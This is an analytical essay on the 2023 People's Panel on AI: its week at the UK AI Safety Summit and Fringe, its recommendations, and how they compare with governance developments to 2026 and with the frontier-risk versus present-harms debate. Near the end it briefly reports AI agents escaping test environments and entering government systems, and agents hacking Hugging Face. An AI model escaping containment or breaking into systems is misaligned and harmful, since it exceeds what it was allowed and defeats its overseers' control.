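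The day ended with an hour of reflection, and Abeba Birhane of the Mozilla Foundation joined the group for it. Members discussed whether AI could have common sense, and whether it could match the "sixth sense" people use to read body language in a job interview. They also learned about model collapse, in which models can deteriorate when developers train them on the output of older ones. One member said, "I didn't expect to have so much to say already."

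### Wednesday 1 November

The panel spent the morning of the summit's opening day using ChatGPT. In one session someone asked it who the UK's prime minister was. It named Boris Johnson, who had left office more than a year before, and gave January 2022 as the date of its last update. Davies reports that many members were surprised to learn that the system relied on text collected up to a certain date rather than live information. Discovering such limits for themselves made some members more hopeful about AI.

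The panel also visited the Kavli Centre's Hopes and Fears Lab at the Living Centre in London. The lab is a cardboard pop-up designed by an artist, where a member of the public and a researcher talk about one subject for 15 minutes. Anyone could drop in free of charge, according to *The Hopes and Fears Lab* (2023) by ai@cam, the University of Cambridge's AI programme. The panel had its own session, where the subjects included health, work, creativity and truth.

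Several members called these conversations a highlight of the week, according to KCESP, which ran the event. One visitor to the London lab had been sceptical about discussing AI and truth, but talked for so long that the 15-minute timer ran out twice. It is much easier to ask one scientist a basic question than to ask it in front of a conference audience. The scientists could benefit too. Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge professor who had signed the open letter, thought that explaining your work to someone else can change how you think about it.

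The panel then attended a Fringe session called "Public Voice and AI", about how to give the public a lasting role in decisions. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology at University College London, mentioned the panel from the stage. During questions, its members asked, "Aren't we approaching this the wrong way around?" They thought the discussion should begin with what was good for society and only then turn to technology.

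That evening, they tried this in small groups. They wrote down questions such as where people want to live, how they want to work and travel, and whether children need school, then considered where AI might fit. After earlier sessions on the creative industries, some of them wondered whether faster scriptwriting was worth having if writers lost their jobs as a result.

### Thursday 2 November

The morning session at the British Library was about AI and the future of work. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *AI Fringe Day 4* (2023) lists speakers including Chloe Smith again, Gina Neff, a Lloyds Banking Group executive, staff from the Institute for the Future of Work, a research body, and someone from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces discrimination law. As at Bletchley Park, there was nobody from a trade union.

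Members walked through the summit's results at the Digital Catapult, a technology innovation centre, where they watched recordings of the closing plenary. They then returned to the British Library to question four experts about what governments, companies, universities and civil society should each do to govern AI:

- Katie Arthur of DSIT;
- Martin Tisné of Luminate Strategic Initiatives, a philanthropic organisation;
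- Jack Stilgoe, representing the research programme Responsible AI UK;
- Abigail Gilbert of the Institute for the Future of Work.

Stilgoe had spoken at the public voice session the day before, and Gilbert was due to speak at the session on work that morning. None of the four worked for an AI company, although members had heard from Clegg on the Tuesday. Arthur's presence allowed the panel to question the department responsible for the summit directly, which the official programme had let the public do only online.

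A Fringe session on protecting democracy followed, with speakers from Adobe, UNESCO, the House of Lords and Glitch, a charity that campaigns against online abuse. Marietje Schaake, who had been at Bletchley Park the day before, also attended. To finish, members wrote a "postcard from the future", imagining life in 2028 if AI was going well.

By this stage, Connected by Data estimated, members had needed only about six hours of discussion, not counting time spent listening to speakers, before they could offer informed views on governing AI. That Thursday, before the panel had written its recommendations, the independent evaluator called the project "highly ambitious" and praised everyone's flexibility.

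### Friday 3 November

The panel had the whole morning to agree its recommendations. Members also reviewed the week, listing what they had been glad to hear at the summit and the Fringe and what they had wanted to hear more about. In the afternoon they gave a presentation of about 15 minutes on the results to an audience at Friends House and on Zoom.

People from techUK, Mozilla, the Ada Lovelace Institute and Google were among those who responded. Antony Walker, techUK's deputy chief executive, told members that of all the week's AI events theirs was "the most important one for me to come to". Praise is easy to give on such occasions, and Mozilla and the Ada Lovelace Institute had helped to pay for the project. Perhaps for this reason, Davies asked the audience for specifics: what had struck them, what the recommendations implied, which of them they would commit to championing and how they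 might involve the public in their own work.

### Members' accounts of the week

Margaret wrote down her impressions a few days after returning home and read them out at the AI UK conference in March 2024. She had gone to London apprehensive about whether she could still take in new information after years in a busy tearoom, where her main concern was keeping customers happy. Terms such as "machine learning" and "generative AI" were new to her, and at first she felt overwhelmed, but the workshops and discussions left her exhilarated. She had never expected to hold clear opinions on such a technical subject, "but now there was so much I wanted to say!"

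Another member, Janet, told the audience at Connected by Data's event how tiring taking part had been. She said members could not stop talking about AI and were waking at 3am to note down questions for the next day. Several members described the experience as life-changing.

These accounts are all enthusiastic, and all reached the public through the organisers, who were more likely to hear from members who wanted to stay involved. Janet did recall one unwelcome moment, when someone at a session suggested that ordinary citizens could not understand AI. She expected the panel to meet this attitude repeatedly, but argued that members did not need to know the technology to ask what value it had and whether society wanted it.

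## What did the panel recommend?

The panel's seven recommendations were mostly about who should make decisions about AI, rather than what those people should decide. Members asked for:

1. a global governing body for AI;
2. a system of governance in the UK that puts citizens at the heart of decisions;
3. awareness-raising about AI across society;
4. a safe transition, with training, to a world of work alongside AI;
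5. a continued national conversation, which would include keeping the panel;
6. inclusive collaboration on a vision of life in which AI serves human needs;
7. transparency at all times from everyone with a stake in AI.

The full text, which Davies published on the day of the presentation, is only a little longer than this. It contains two specific mechanisms, a training fund that employers would pay for and a "black box flight recorder" for AI models, which members offered as examples rather than firm demands. Much of the reasoning is in the panel's chapter of the AI Fringe report, which Connected by Data edited and which states that members did not agree on every point.

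Neither healthcare nor climate change appears in the seven recommendations, although both interested the members. Many of their hopeful examples at the first meeting came from healthcare, and by the Wednesday they were also asking whether people were using AI in the right ways to tackle climate change.

### A global governing body

The panel wanted a body of citizens, impartial experts and governments from around the world. It would get regulators to work together and would include the Global South, meaning the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The panel did not list companies as participants, although it gave industry a part in its plan for the UK. It may have used "impartial" to exclude company employees, but it did not explain the word.

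Few remarks by members about this idea are on record. They thought international involvement should be one of the values underpinning AI, and they were glad to have heard comparisons during the week with safety in the nuclear and airline industries. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, while the International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards that national governments enforce. The panel did not say whether its proposed body would inspect, set standards or do something else. It also did not say who would pay, how citizens would be chosen to represent the whole world, or what would happen to a country that ignored the body's decisions.

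In August 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution creating two bodies that now do some of this work. One, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, assesses evidence on how AI is changing people's lives. It published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, with findings on subjects from the economy to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

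The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested groups. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) reports that more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states attended the first one, in Geneva that July. This is much closer to what the panel wanted for the Global South than the 28-country summit at Bletchley Park was. But the Dialogue is only a forum for discussion. Participants disagreed even about the basis for a common approach. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, which speaks for most developing countries, did not mention human rights in its statement. The most promising common theme was access to the technology.

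The first Dialogue's chairs acknowledged in September that views still differed on the "institutional forms of AI governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) notes. Governments meet again in New York in May 2027. Civil society groups, academics and companies took part in Geneva, but EJIL: Talk! mentions no equivalent of the citizens the panel wanted to include.

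### Citizens in UK decisions

The panel proposed a two-step process for the UK. Roundtables of scientists, researchers, ethicists, civil society, academics and industry would first provide evidence. Government and citizens would then work with the roundtables on decisions.

One member argued that neither ministers nor AI experts should decide alone: "They need to come to the middle, and the middle is us: citizens." The same member wanted citizens to be able to say that a use of AI had gone too far, or that a medical advance was so good that the country should adopt it straight away. Margaret Colling, the tearoom worker on the panel, argued in Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public* that the public were "perfectly capable of forming opinions, on any matter pertaining to our daily lives", as long as they had the relevant information.

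The organisers later changed the second step slightly. The version that Tennison and Davies give omits the roundtables and has government and citizens "work together on decisions" after hearing the evidence. Companies only give evidence in this version, whereas under the panel's wording they could help make decisions. The organisers may only have meant to tidy an awkward sentence.

Neither version specifies how much power citizens would have. Suppose a hospital wants to use AI to decide which patients a doctor sees first. Specialists could report how often the system makes mistakes, and citizens could discuss which mistakes are tolerable. The panel did not say whose decision would stand if the citizens then rejected the system and the health secretary approved it. It also did not say how to choose the citizens or which decisions were important enough to involve them. Davies mentions that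 members discussed some conditions for making this work, including agreement on who should be involved and help for officials and others in listening to the public.

The proposal for a continued national conversation would have kept the existing panel so that the public had a voice as AI changed. Members supported it with their comparison to jury service. Members of a standing panel don't need to start from the beginning each time, but people who spend years discussing AI with officials and companies gradually become less like the public they were chosen to reflect. A jury avoids this problem because it breaks up after its verdict. The panel didn't specify a term of office, budget or sponsor. Its members did keep meeting monthly on Zoom into 2024, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024).

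### Awareness across society

The panel wanted people to learn about AI "from the classroom to the home" and from the workplace to the community. It wanted them to hear about the opportunities and the risks, such as addiction to social media.

One member who had become more hopeful during the week still saw "an absolute need for education", especially from a young age, because people have to learn to tell what is real. But schools would have to give teachers time and resources, and the member asked, "where is this money going to come from?" The panel did not answer that question or say who should run the programme.

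This recommendation was for public education about AI rather than better publicity for it. In the second bulletin, Davies noted that the government's summary of its pre-summit events had reported concern that public scepticism and fear were holding back the use of AI. Officials seemed to him to think that campaigns about AI's benefits might be the solution. The panel's discussions suggested otherwise, since learning more about particular technologies might lead people to trust some of them more and others less. Education may have succeeded even if it makes people warier of their smart speakers, which would be a failure for a publicity campaign.

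In 2026 the government was funding training in AI skills, mainly for work. Computer Weekly's *UK government pumps £200m into AI skills and adoption* (2026) reports on a fund to train businesses and help them adopt AI. In Barnsley, a town in northern England, ministers were paying for four training projects, one of which would take mobile units to hospital and care staff and the wider community. The Cabinet Office's *Care workers, women returning to employment and builders to gain practical AI* (2026) describes taster sessions there to build people's confidence. Such sessions could meet part of the panel's request, but learning to prepare a tender with AI doesn't teach people how a social media feed keeps them scrolling.

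### Training and the "tax pot"

Members had been thinking about jobs since the first Zoom call. They worried that AI would eliminate some jobs and change those that remained. They recommended a safe transition that left nobody behind, perhaps with "a tax pot dedicated to training and reskilling" that employers would contribute to. One member described the aim as moving the workforce into a different area and "giving the opportunity equally".

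According to Connected by Data, this proposal most impressed one audience member on the Friday, who called it "specific and tangible with training and taxes". When Tennison and Davies listed the recommendations in a later essay, they mentioned the training but not the tax. They may have been saving space, but this omitted the part of the proposal that specified who should pay.

The panel did not set a rate or say whether every employer would pay into the fund, or only those that replaced staff with AI. It also did not say who would qualify for training or what people would live on while they retrained. The UK already had a training tax in 2023, the Apprenticeship Levy, which cost large employers 0.5% of their pay bill above £3 million. A firm with a pay bill of £10 million would owe £35,000 a year. If it used AI to halve that bill, it would owe £10,000. A fund on this model would collect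 less from a firm just as more of its former staff needed help. Taxing profits or the use of AI would avoid that, but profits can move abroad and there is no agreed way to measure how much AI a firm uses.

By 2026 the debate in Britain was more about how to encourage employers to train people. *Building an AI-ready workforce* (Grant, 2026) presents a report by the Learning and Work Institute, a research organisation, and the Rigby Foundation. They found that the skills system lacked the investment to fill gaps and asked the government to strengthen incentives for employers. *AI skills investment could boost the UK economy by £80 billion* (Woollacott, 2026) describes one of their ideas, a Skills Tax Credit. Employers would pay more tax under the panel's fund, whereas a tax credit would reward those that train people. The credit might suit small firms better, since 26% of small organisations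 were not using AI, compared with 3% of large ones. But it would do little for people who have already been laid off.

The government's own contributions are modest. The Barnsley projects share just over £800,000. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced £10 million a year to study how AI will reshape jobs and how the country should prepare. Ministers promise not to leave workers behind, much as the panel asked. None of these measures is a dedicated retraining fund with employer contributions.

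### A vision of life with AI

The recommendation on a shared vision is the vaguest of the seven. The panel asked for "inclusive collaboration" to set out a life in which AI is used "to enhance and balance human needs", but didn't add a sentence explaining this. Yet the panel's chapter in the AI Fringe report treats the recommendation as the main challenge to governments.

The idea came from the members' complaint that people were approaching AI the wrong way around, by starting with the technology. Helena Hollis, a social researcher at Connected by Data, later supported their approach in Computer Weekly, arguing that only certain people can answer what AI can do, while anybody can say what sort of life they want and how AI could support it. One panel member, for instance, wanted technology to focus more on accessibility and on improving disabled people's lives.

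Members had already sketched such a vision on the Thursday, in their "postcard from the future". Connected by Data recorded what they hoped to see in 2028 if AI was going well:

- Good education about AI means the future is not frightening.
- Learning is tailored to each person.
- Transport is cheaper and more automated, with self-driving cars for those who want them.
- AI helps cancer research and takes on routine health service work, such as prescriptions.
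- Better crop rotation raises yields and reduces world hunger.
- Analysis of land use, together with better inheritance policies, makes housing affordable.
- AI detects harmful content, and breaking the law has serious consequences.
- People work "smarter, not harder", and those who lose their jobs are not forgotten.
- Life involves fewer screens, and people with limited mobility regain some independence.

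This list is more cheerful than the words members chose on their first evening suggested, and it is quite practical. Automating prescriptions, for instance, doesn't require a new kind of AI. In several of the postcards, AI is the smaller part of the solution. Software can find land for houses, but councils have to permit the building and someone has to pay for it. The wish for fewer screens conflicts with the interests of companies that earn more the longer people look at them.

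The list contains no figures, so nobody could use it to measure progress. It also does not set priorities, as a proper statement of the vision would. A government with limited money would need to know whether members wanted cheaper transport or tailored lessons first.

### The red lines

Members also discussed red lines, things that AI should never do. The AI Fringe report lists four:

- increasing inequality or division in society;
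- profiling people in ways that undermine equality or create an atmosphere of discrimination;
- abusing personal data;
- replacing human interaction where that is the best option for society.

For the last of these, Davies adds the example of critical roles such as judges, jurors and court decisions.

A ban on AI judges is the easiest of these rules to enforce, because anyone can see whether a person or a machine is deciding a case. A judge who always accepts a machine's advice would be a harder problem. The rule on inequality is much harder to enforce. A tool that makes well-paid lawyers more productive might widen the gap between them and other workers without mistreating anybody, and it is unclear whether the panel would have wanted to ban it. The rule makes more sense as an aim for policy than as a test for individual products.

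The report's editors judged that social media platforms were already using AI in ways that often risked crossing these red lines. The panel did not say who should enforce the red lines, and none of them appears in its seven recommendations.

### The flight recorder

The last recommendation was for "stakeholders acting with transparency at all times". The panel's example was a black box flight recorder for AI models that would protect intellectual property but "can be shared openly when things go wrong".

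The panel wanted AI companies to keep a record like an aircraft's black box, which stores instrument readings and cockpit sound throughout a flight. Normally nobody needs to examine the recordings, but after a crash investigators can use them to work out what happened. (Engineers also call AI models black boxes, but they mean that it is hard to see how a model reaches its answers.) The recommendation was a compromise between one member who wanted "full disclosure on things such as social media algorithms" and another who thought honesty with the public had to be balanced against making money.

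The panel did not specify what the record would contain. The AI Fringe report describes it as a tamper-proof audit trail of "private activity", which could mean what a company does while building a model or what the model does once people are using it. Investigators would probably need both. If an AI system turned down a loan application, a useful log would show which version of the model was running, its input, its decision and whether a member of staff checked the result. Development records would show whether the company had tested the system for bias and who had approved its release. Even a complete log might not explain why the model refused the loan, but investigators could rerun the application with a different postcode to see whether the decision changed.

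Accounts of the recommendation differ on who could see the record. In the panel's own text, it is "shared openly", which suggests publication. In the AI Fringe version, it is available to investigators and inquiries when that is in the public interest. Tennison and Davies write only that it is "shared". The AI Fringe version is the most workable, because publishing the whole record would expose the trade secrets that the panel had promised to protect.

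When to open the sealed record is harder to settle. An aeroplane crash is obvious, but if a lender's system unfairly refuses one applicant in 50, each rejected applicant sees only their own refusal, and the evidence of a pattern may exist only in the record. A rule that nobody may open it until something has gone wrong could therefore prevent anyone from discovering the problem. The public interest test in the AI Fringe report would allow the record to be opened earlier, for example after a certain number of complaints. The panel did not say whether a regulator, a court or the company itself would apply the test.

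Sealing the record would protect trade secrets from competitors, and investigators could publish their findings without the underlying data. Instead of handing its logs to a regulator in advance, a company could run its log each day through a standard mathematical function that produces a short code, called a hash, and send the regulator only the hash. The hash would reveal practically nothing about the log. If investigators later obtained the log, they could run it through the same function, and a single altered word would produce a different hash. This would reveal changes made after the company sent the hash, but it would not show that the company had recorded everything. Inspectors would have to check the recording system itself to establish that.

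The logs would also contain private information, since users tell chatbots about their health, marriages and jobs. A permanent record of those conversations could lead to the abuse of personal data, which members had made a red line, yet the panel mentioned protection only for intellectual property. Deleting logs after a few weeks would reduce the danger but also destroy evidence of harms that take years to notice.

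### Laws with consequences

According to the AI Fringe report, the panel called for binding regulation, with penalties for those who did not comply. "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?" one member asked. Members looked at what the European Union was doing and questioned why the UK was not developing stronger law of its own. Binding regulation was perhaps their most forceful demand, yet the seven recommendations mention regulation only in connection with international cooperation. Members did not say what the penalties should be or which regulator should impose them.

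The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes duties of this kind. It requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to keep automatic logs, and it requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

In *Guardrails for growth*, a report dated 18 November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identify ten gaps in how Britain deals with AI risks. The country still lacked mandatory incident reporting, legal powers to access models, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and redress for people harmed by AI, among other measures. The MPs wrote the report after AI agents had escaped from test environments and entered government systems, events of which investigators would want a reliable record.

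*UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the government has been planning changes to legislation and a new way of responding to AI incidents. Responding to an incident is different from requiring companies to record it. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found that in October the government was still struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover.

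## What did the panel say about frontier risk and present harms?

On the Friday morning, before presenting its recommendations, the panel reviewed the summit and the Fringe in two short lists. Members wanted to hear more about present harms, especially those of social media, but they did not ask anyone to stop working on frontier risk. They also wanted more practical work on one frontier risk, the possible use of AI as a weapon of mass destruction.

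### The two lists

According to Davies, the panel was glad to hear:

- a focus on the creative industries, education, jobs and elections;
- the Bletchley Declaration's acknowledgement that AI safety matters, and comparisons with nuclear and airline safety;
- the need for regulation, and an emphasis on governance;
- the politics of AI, including the fact that some people think AI is a bad idea.

It wanted to hear more about:

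- AI and climate, with a "meaningful focus";
- the power that technologists hold, and who ought to have it;
- the current harms of AI, particularly through social media;
- practical safety systems for AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction;
- how to involve citizens, and democracy at every level.

These slide notes record no votes or ranking, so an item may reflect the view of the whole group or of one persistent member. The notes are also loosely worded. The Declaration contains no comparison with nuclear power or airlines, so members must have heard it elsewhere. They may have heard it in the recording of the summit's closing plenary, since the roundtable on science had concluded that AI had "a lot to learn from safety engineering".

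The comparison suggests that members could want care taken over extreme AI risks without believing that a catastrophe was likely, just as passengers expect someone to have checked a plane's engines even though they don't expect it to crash.

"AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction" could mean a weapon that AI controls, or a biological weapon that someone builds with a chatbot's help. Officials at Bletchley Park worried mainly about the second. Either would be a frontier risk, and neither had happened, so the panel was asking for protection against something that the open letter would probably have called speculative. The panel complained that it had heard too little about practical ways to prevent such a weapon.

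The panel and the letter agreed on much else, including present harms, the power of technology companies and the need to involve the public. Connected by Data helped to coordinate the letter and published the panel's lists, but it evidently did not remove the item that fitted its campaign least well. In a comment beneath the lists, Davies called for taking safety seriously "both in the here-and-now, and for the long-term".

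Social media was the panel's clearest example of a present harm. According to the AI Fringe report, members worried about its effects on mental health and about misinformation. On the power of technologists, Connected by Data noted that Thursday's speakers had said a start-up solving the problems of wealthy men could raise money far more easily than a project for grassroots needs.

### How members' views changed

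On the first Zoom call, members asked, "How safe is AI? Can it get into the wrong hands?" Davies records that half of the ten words they chose to describe their feelings that evening expressed fear or doubt. Their second question raised the issue of misuse six days before their first Fringe session.

Much of Tuesday's discussion was about data. Members hoped that companies would store personal data safely and respect privacy, but they worried that the data used to train AI would perpetuate inequality, and that developers spent too little time making it fair (Davies). By Wednesday evening they were also discussing who owned and ran AI, and their worry about it falling into the wrong hands now seemed to include companies as well as criminals. One member remarked that "what could be good in the public sector, could be dangerous in the private".

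That evening, the organisers asked whether members' hopes and fears had changed. One member was "still on the fence" but had "different hopes and concerns". Another had decided to learn about AI "instead of ignoring it and hoping it will go away" (Davies).

One of the facilitators reported that, by the end of the week, a number of members had fewer fears, felt more positive about AI and were more confident that they could challenge it when it worked against their interests. The bulletins contain quotations rather than counts, so they don't show how many people changed their views or by how much. The group still wanted binding laws with penalties. Davies lists kindness, empathy and attention to today's problems, including the struggles of younger people, among the values the group thought should guide AI.

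The speakers may have influenced these changes. On the Tuesday, Shadbolt told the audience that there was "nothing at home in the circuits" of frontier models, as Neff recorded. The panel also heard Clegg that afternoon. *Meta exec and former U.K. Deputy Prime Minister compares AI fears* (Hogg, 2023) reports that, at a London event that week, he likened worries about AI to past moral panics over video games, radio and the bicycle. None of the speakers named in the bulletins came from an organisation that works mainly on extreme risks. Members followed the summit's results, which discussed those risks at length, but overall they probably heard more reassurance than alarm. This makes their request for safeguards against weapons more significant.

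### How the panel's priorities compare with the summit's

The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains short summaries of the eight roundtables held on 1 November. The government discussed these summaries with the roundtable chairs. Together, the summaries and the Declaration cover most of the panel's concerns, but with different emphases.

| Subject | The summit | The panel |
|---|---|---|
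| Misuse | The latest models make some attacks "slightly easier", and the risk will grow | Wanted practical safeguards against AI as a weapon |
| Loss of control | Unlikely with current models, uncertain with future ones | Put it on neither list |
| Media and information | Deceptive content, elections and online safety | Wanted more on the harms of social media |
| Climate | AI can help to solve the problem | Wanted a more meaningful discussion |
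| Concentrated power | A brief warning from the roundtable on science | Wanted more on who has power and who should |
| Public involvement | Governments should put citizens on advisory boards | Wanted to know how citizens would take part |

The roundtable on misuse came closest to the panel's position on weapons. Its participants thought GPT-4 and similar models gave slightly more help to unsophisticated attackers, including those designing biological or chemical weapons. They wanted governments to add to the safeguards companies had begun to build, especially through testing. Testing can show that a model gives dangerous advice, but someone must then stop its release or block the advice. The summit's agreement on testing appeared only on the Thursday, so panel members had little time to consider it before they wrote their lists.

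Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired the roundtable on loss of control. Participants thought current AI systems were fairly easy to control because the systems needed human prompting, usually failed at long-term planning and could do little in the physical or digital world. They saw no existential risk from these systems but could not rule one out from later models. They also discussed pausing some parts of frontier development.

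The panel did not list loss of control, but it shared some of the more ordinary concerns of Teo's group. Panel members had asked on the first call what would happen if people came to rely on AI every day. Teo's group wanted society to avoid overreliance and agreed that nobody should hand certain decisions to an AI. The panel likewise objected to AI judges and jurors.

The roundtable that Marietje Schaake chaired used stronger language about social harms than the panel did, describing the risks from known frontier AI as "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". It also wanted governments to seek out a wide cross-section of citizens, including young people. Some of the summit's guests therefore shared the panel's wish for more on public involvement, but the roundtable did not explain how governments should choose these citizens or what influence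 they would have.

The difference is clearer in what governments agreed to do. In the UK Government's text of the Declaration, the countries call bias, privacy and other everyday problems "critically important", but the closing agenda for action is specifically about frontier risk. Neither the Declaration nor the roundtable summaries mention social media feeds, which use much simpler AI than GPT-4 to recommend videos. Panel members could reasonably have welcomed the Declaration and still thought it did little about the AI they used every day.

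Panel members also saw a gap on climate. They found the examples of AI helping with it that they heard at the Fringe very limited, although the Declaration lists climate among the opportunities for AI and Schaake's roundtable hoped AI would help overcome the climate crisis. They also discussed whether the way people were using AI was itself "climate resilient". Academics contributing to the AI Fringe report had a similar worry, and wanted accurate figures for the carbon footprint of data centres.

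### Does attention to extreme risks displace present harms?

The disagreement behind these lists was partly about which risks deserved attention. One expert quoted by the University of Oxford (2023) thought it wrong to focus on long-term risks "when people are not feeling safe at the moment". *After the Summit* (2023) quotes the Ada Lovelace Institute as reporting that many in industry, academia and civil society found the summit's focus too narrow because people were already suffering harm without adequate protection.

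Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out this "distraction argument" step by step. On this view, talk of human extinction has four effects:

1. It adds to the hype about AI and attracts investment.
2. It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for regulating themselves.
3. It helps companies to steer public debate towards future risks.
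4. It leads politicians to write laws for future systems.

If talk of extinction has these effects, the argument continues, it distracts people from the harm AI is doing today.

Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence for most of this. The success of ChatGPT more simply explains both the investment and the alarm. California's governor signed several laws on current problems such as deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, but these examples are easy to check.

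Not all technology companies promoted talk of catastrophe, either. Clegg, a senior executive at Meta, dismissed it. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, suspected that large companies were using such fears to avoid competition from openly released models. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the existential threat. Ng and Hinton may both be right, since a company can exploit a sincere warning.

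Political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi have since tested how headlines about AI affect public opinion. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* describes their three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about present threats such as discrimination, or about AI's benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased fear of catastrophe, but participants remained more worried about present problems. This is good evidence that people can worry about more than one kind of risk. The panel fits the same pattern, since members spent a week following a summit on extreme dangers and still wanted to discuss social media.

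But the experiments measured people's concern, whereas the open letter was also about how the government used its time. A summit has a fixed number of hours and seats, so a session on biological weapons takes the place of one on unfair dismissal. Money is limited too. Civil society contributors to the AI Fringe report thought the new AI Safety Institute was wrong to concentrate on advanced models when the government was already using AI to give the public advice on pensions and tax. Swoboda and colleagues concede that there may be such trade-offs. For instance, removing biased material from training data might reduce discrimination but do nothing to prevent extinction.

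They defend the summit's focus by comparing it with climate summits, which prioritize global warming over habitat loss. The comparison is weaker than it looks because habitat loss has its own UN summits, whereas the UK government had left present AI harms to various other bodies.

The best argument for acting early is that some mistakes cannot be undone. The roundtable on unpredictable advances pointed out that nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once its developer has released it for anyone to download. Waiting for proof of harm could therefore mean acting too late. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) likewise thought future systems could cause catastrophic harm if safety did not become a priority.

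How much weight this deserves depends on how likely the catastrophe is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) examines one of the main reasons for expecting a disaster, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power. According to the paper, if such arguments fail, working on immediate harms from AI, or on poverty and climate change, may become more attractive. But doubts about AI seeking power do not rule out misuse, which requires only a capable model and a person with bad intentions. Misuse was the danger members had asked about on their first evening.

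Many people at the summit refused to choose between frontier risks and present harms. In the UK Government's summary of the event, participants say that work on the two is "not mutually exclusive" and that both deserve the same urgency. In Partnership on AI's *UK AI Safety Summit*, Rebecca Finlay, who chaired the roundtable on national policy, also described a clear wish to avoid a binary choice. These statements were easy to make, and the summit's firmest commitments, on testing models and reviewing the science, were about frontier AI.

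Some measures address both frontier risk and present harms. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against a sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and other harms, and the panel's flight recorder would help investigators of either. The remedy for the summit's neglect of present harms was to add them to its agenda, which the panel's lists also support.

Industry contributors to the AI Fringe report also wanted governments to prioritise present-day concerns while preparing for existential risks. They reasoned that existential risks "fall outside the general public's sphere of influence". The panel evidently disagreed, since it thought it appropriate for ordinary people to raise the subject of weapons. Few citizens can test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, but they can still have a say in how governments handle that risk, just as they have a say in whether their country builds nuclear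 reactors that few of them could inspect.

### How far the verdict depended on the tools of 2023

A facilitator summarised the Wednesday by saying, "Understanding the limits seems to help us be more hopeful." Some of those limits were in medicine. After talking to scientists, one member concluded that AI "can't be better than an existing doctor" without suitable data, and another concluded that its main benefit seemed to be saving time.

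ChatGPT was already gaining access to information about recent events. OpenAI had begun letting paying users search the web that autumn, and chatbots now do this routinely, although the underlying models are still trained on data that ends at a certain date. The member's point about medical data is less dated.

The larger limits have changed too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes general-purpose AI as improving faster than many experts expected. In the year before its publication in February, several systems solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, and reports of attackers using AI became more frequent and detailed. Several developers also released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. In 2023, the roundtable on misuse thought the best models made such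 attacks only slightly easier.

Teo's roundtable was reassured that AI planned poorly and had limited ability to act, but warned that both would probably improve. In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face. This showed how much both had improved, because breaking into another company's systems takes a series of steps.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) finds that misuse and crime, threats to reliable information and risks to critical systems are already more pronounced, both in what models can do and in actual incidents, while changes to employment and education are still emerging. In 2023, people usually put weapons among the remote risks and jobs among the present ones, but by this account there is now stronger evidence for misuse than for effects on jobs. Workers may still have been harmed, since a person can lose a job to a faulty algorithm in a day, years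 before the effects on the whole labour market can be measured.

Some of the panel's optimism may have come from ChatGPT's outdated answers, which still had Boris Johnson as prime minister, but that is no longer a good reason to feel safer. Members had other reasons too. One became more hopeful on finding that "a lot of the stuff I was going to say is already there", and others had gained the confidence to object when AI treated them badly.

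The panel's requests hold up much better than its reassurance because none of them assumed that AI would stay weak. The need for practical safeguards against weapons is more obvious now than it was then, and social media is still harmful. The main risk missing from the panel's lists is loss of control, which members might well have added if they had watched an AI agent work unsupervised on a computer. A standing panel could try the new tools each year and revise its lists, which is a better reason to keep one going than the comparison with jury service that members gave.

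## How much weight can the views of eleven people bear?

The panel is useful evidence of what members of the public may conclude after four days of learning about AI, but very poor evidence of how many other people would agree. Large surveys since 2023 support its general demands for regulation and help with retraining. They give weaker support to its wish for citizens to share in decisions, which was also the cause its organisers campaigned for.

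### What eleven people can and cannot measure

A survey measures how common an opinion is, usually among people who have spent little time on the subject, while a mini-public is meant to provide a considered judgement. In *Good Practice Principles for Deliberative Processes for Public Decision Making*, the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation, describes groups that meet for at least a day to "learn, deliberate, and develop collective recommendations". It thinks these groups suit dilemmas about values, problems with trade-offs, and long-term issues.

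If the panel were treated as a poll of a simple random sample, the usual 95% margin of error would be 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of people and p is the share of the country who hold the view. For 11 people from an evenly split country (p = 0.5), that is 1.96 × √(0.25/11), or about 30 percentage points in either direction. The formula is rough for such a small sample, but an exact calculation also shows a wide spread. In an evenly split country, 11 people picked at random would divide 8 to 3, or more unequally, about 23% of the time.

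A small panel can also miss a view altogether. If one person in ten holds it, the chance that a random panel of 11 includes none of them is 0.9 to the power 11, or about 31%. In an assembly of 50, the chance would be about 0.5%. Rarer experiences are even easier to miss. If faulty software had denied loans to one person in 50, there would be an 80% chance that a panel of 11 included none of them. The open letter's signatories most wanted people like these at the summit.

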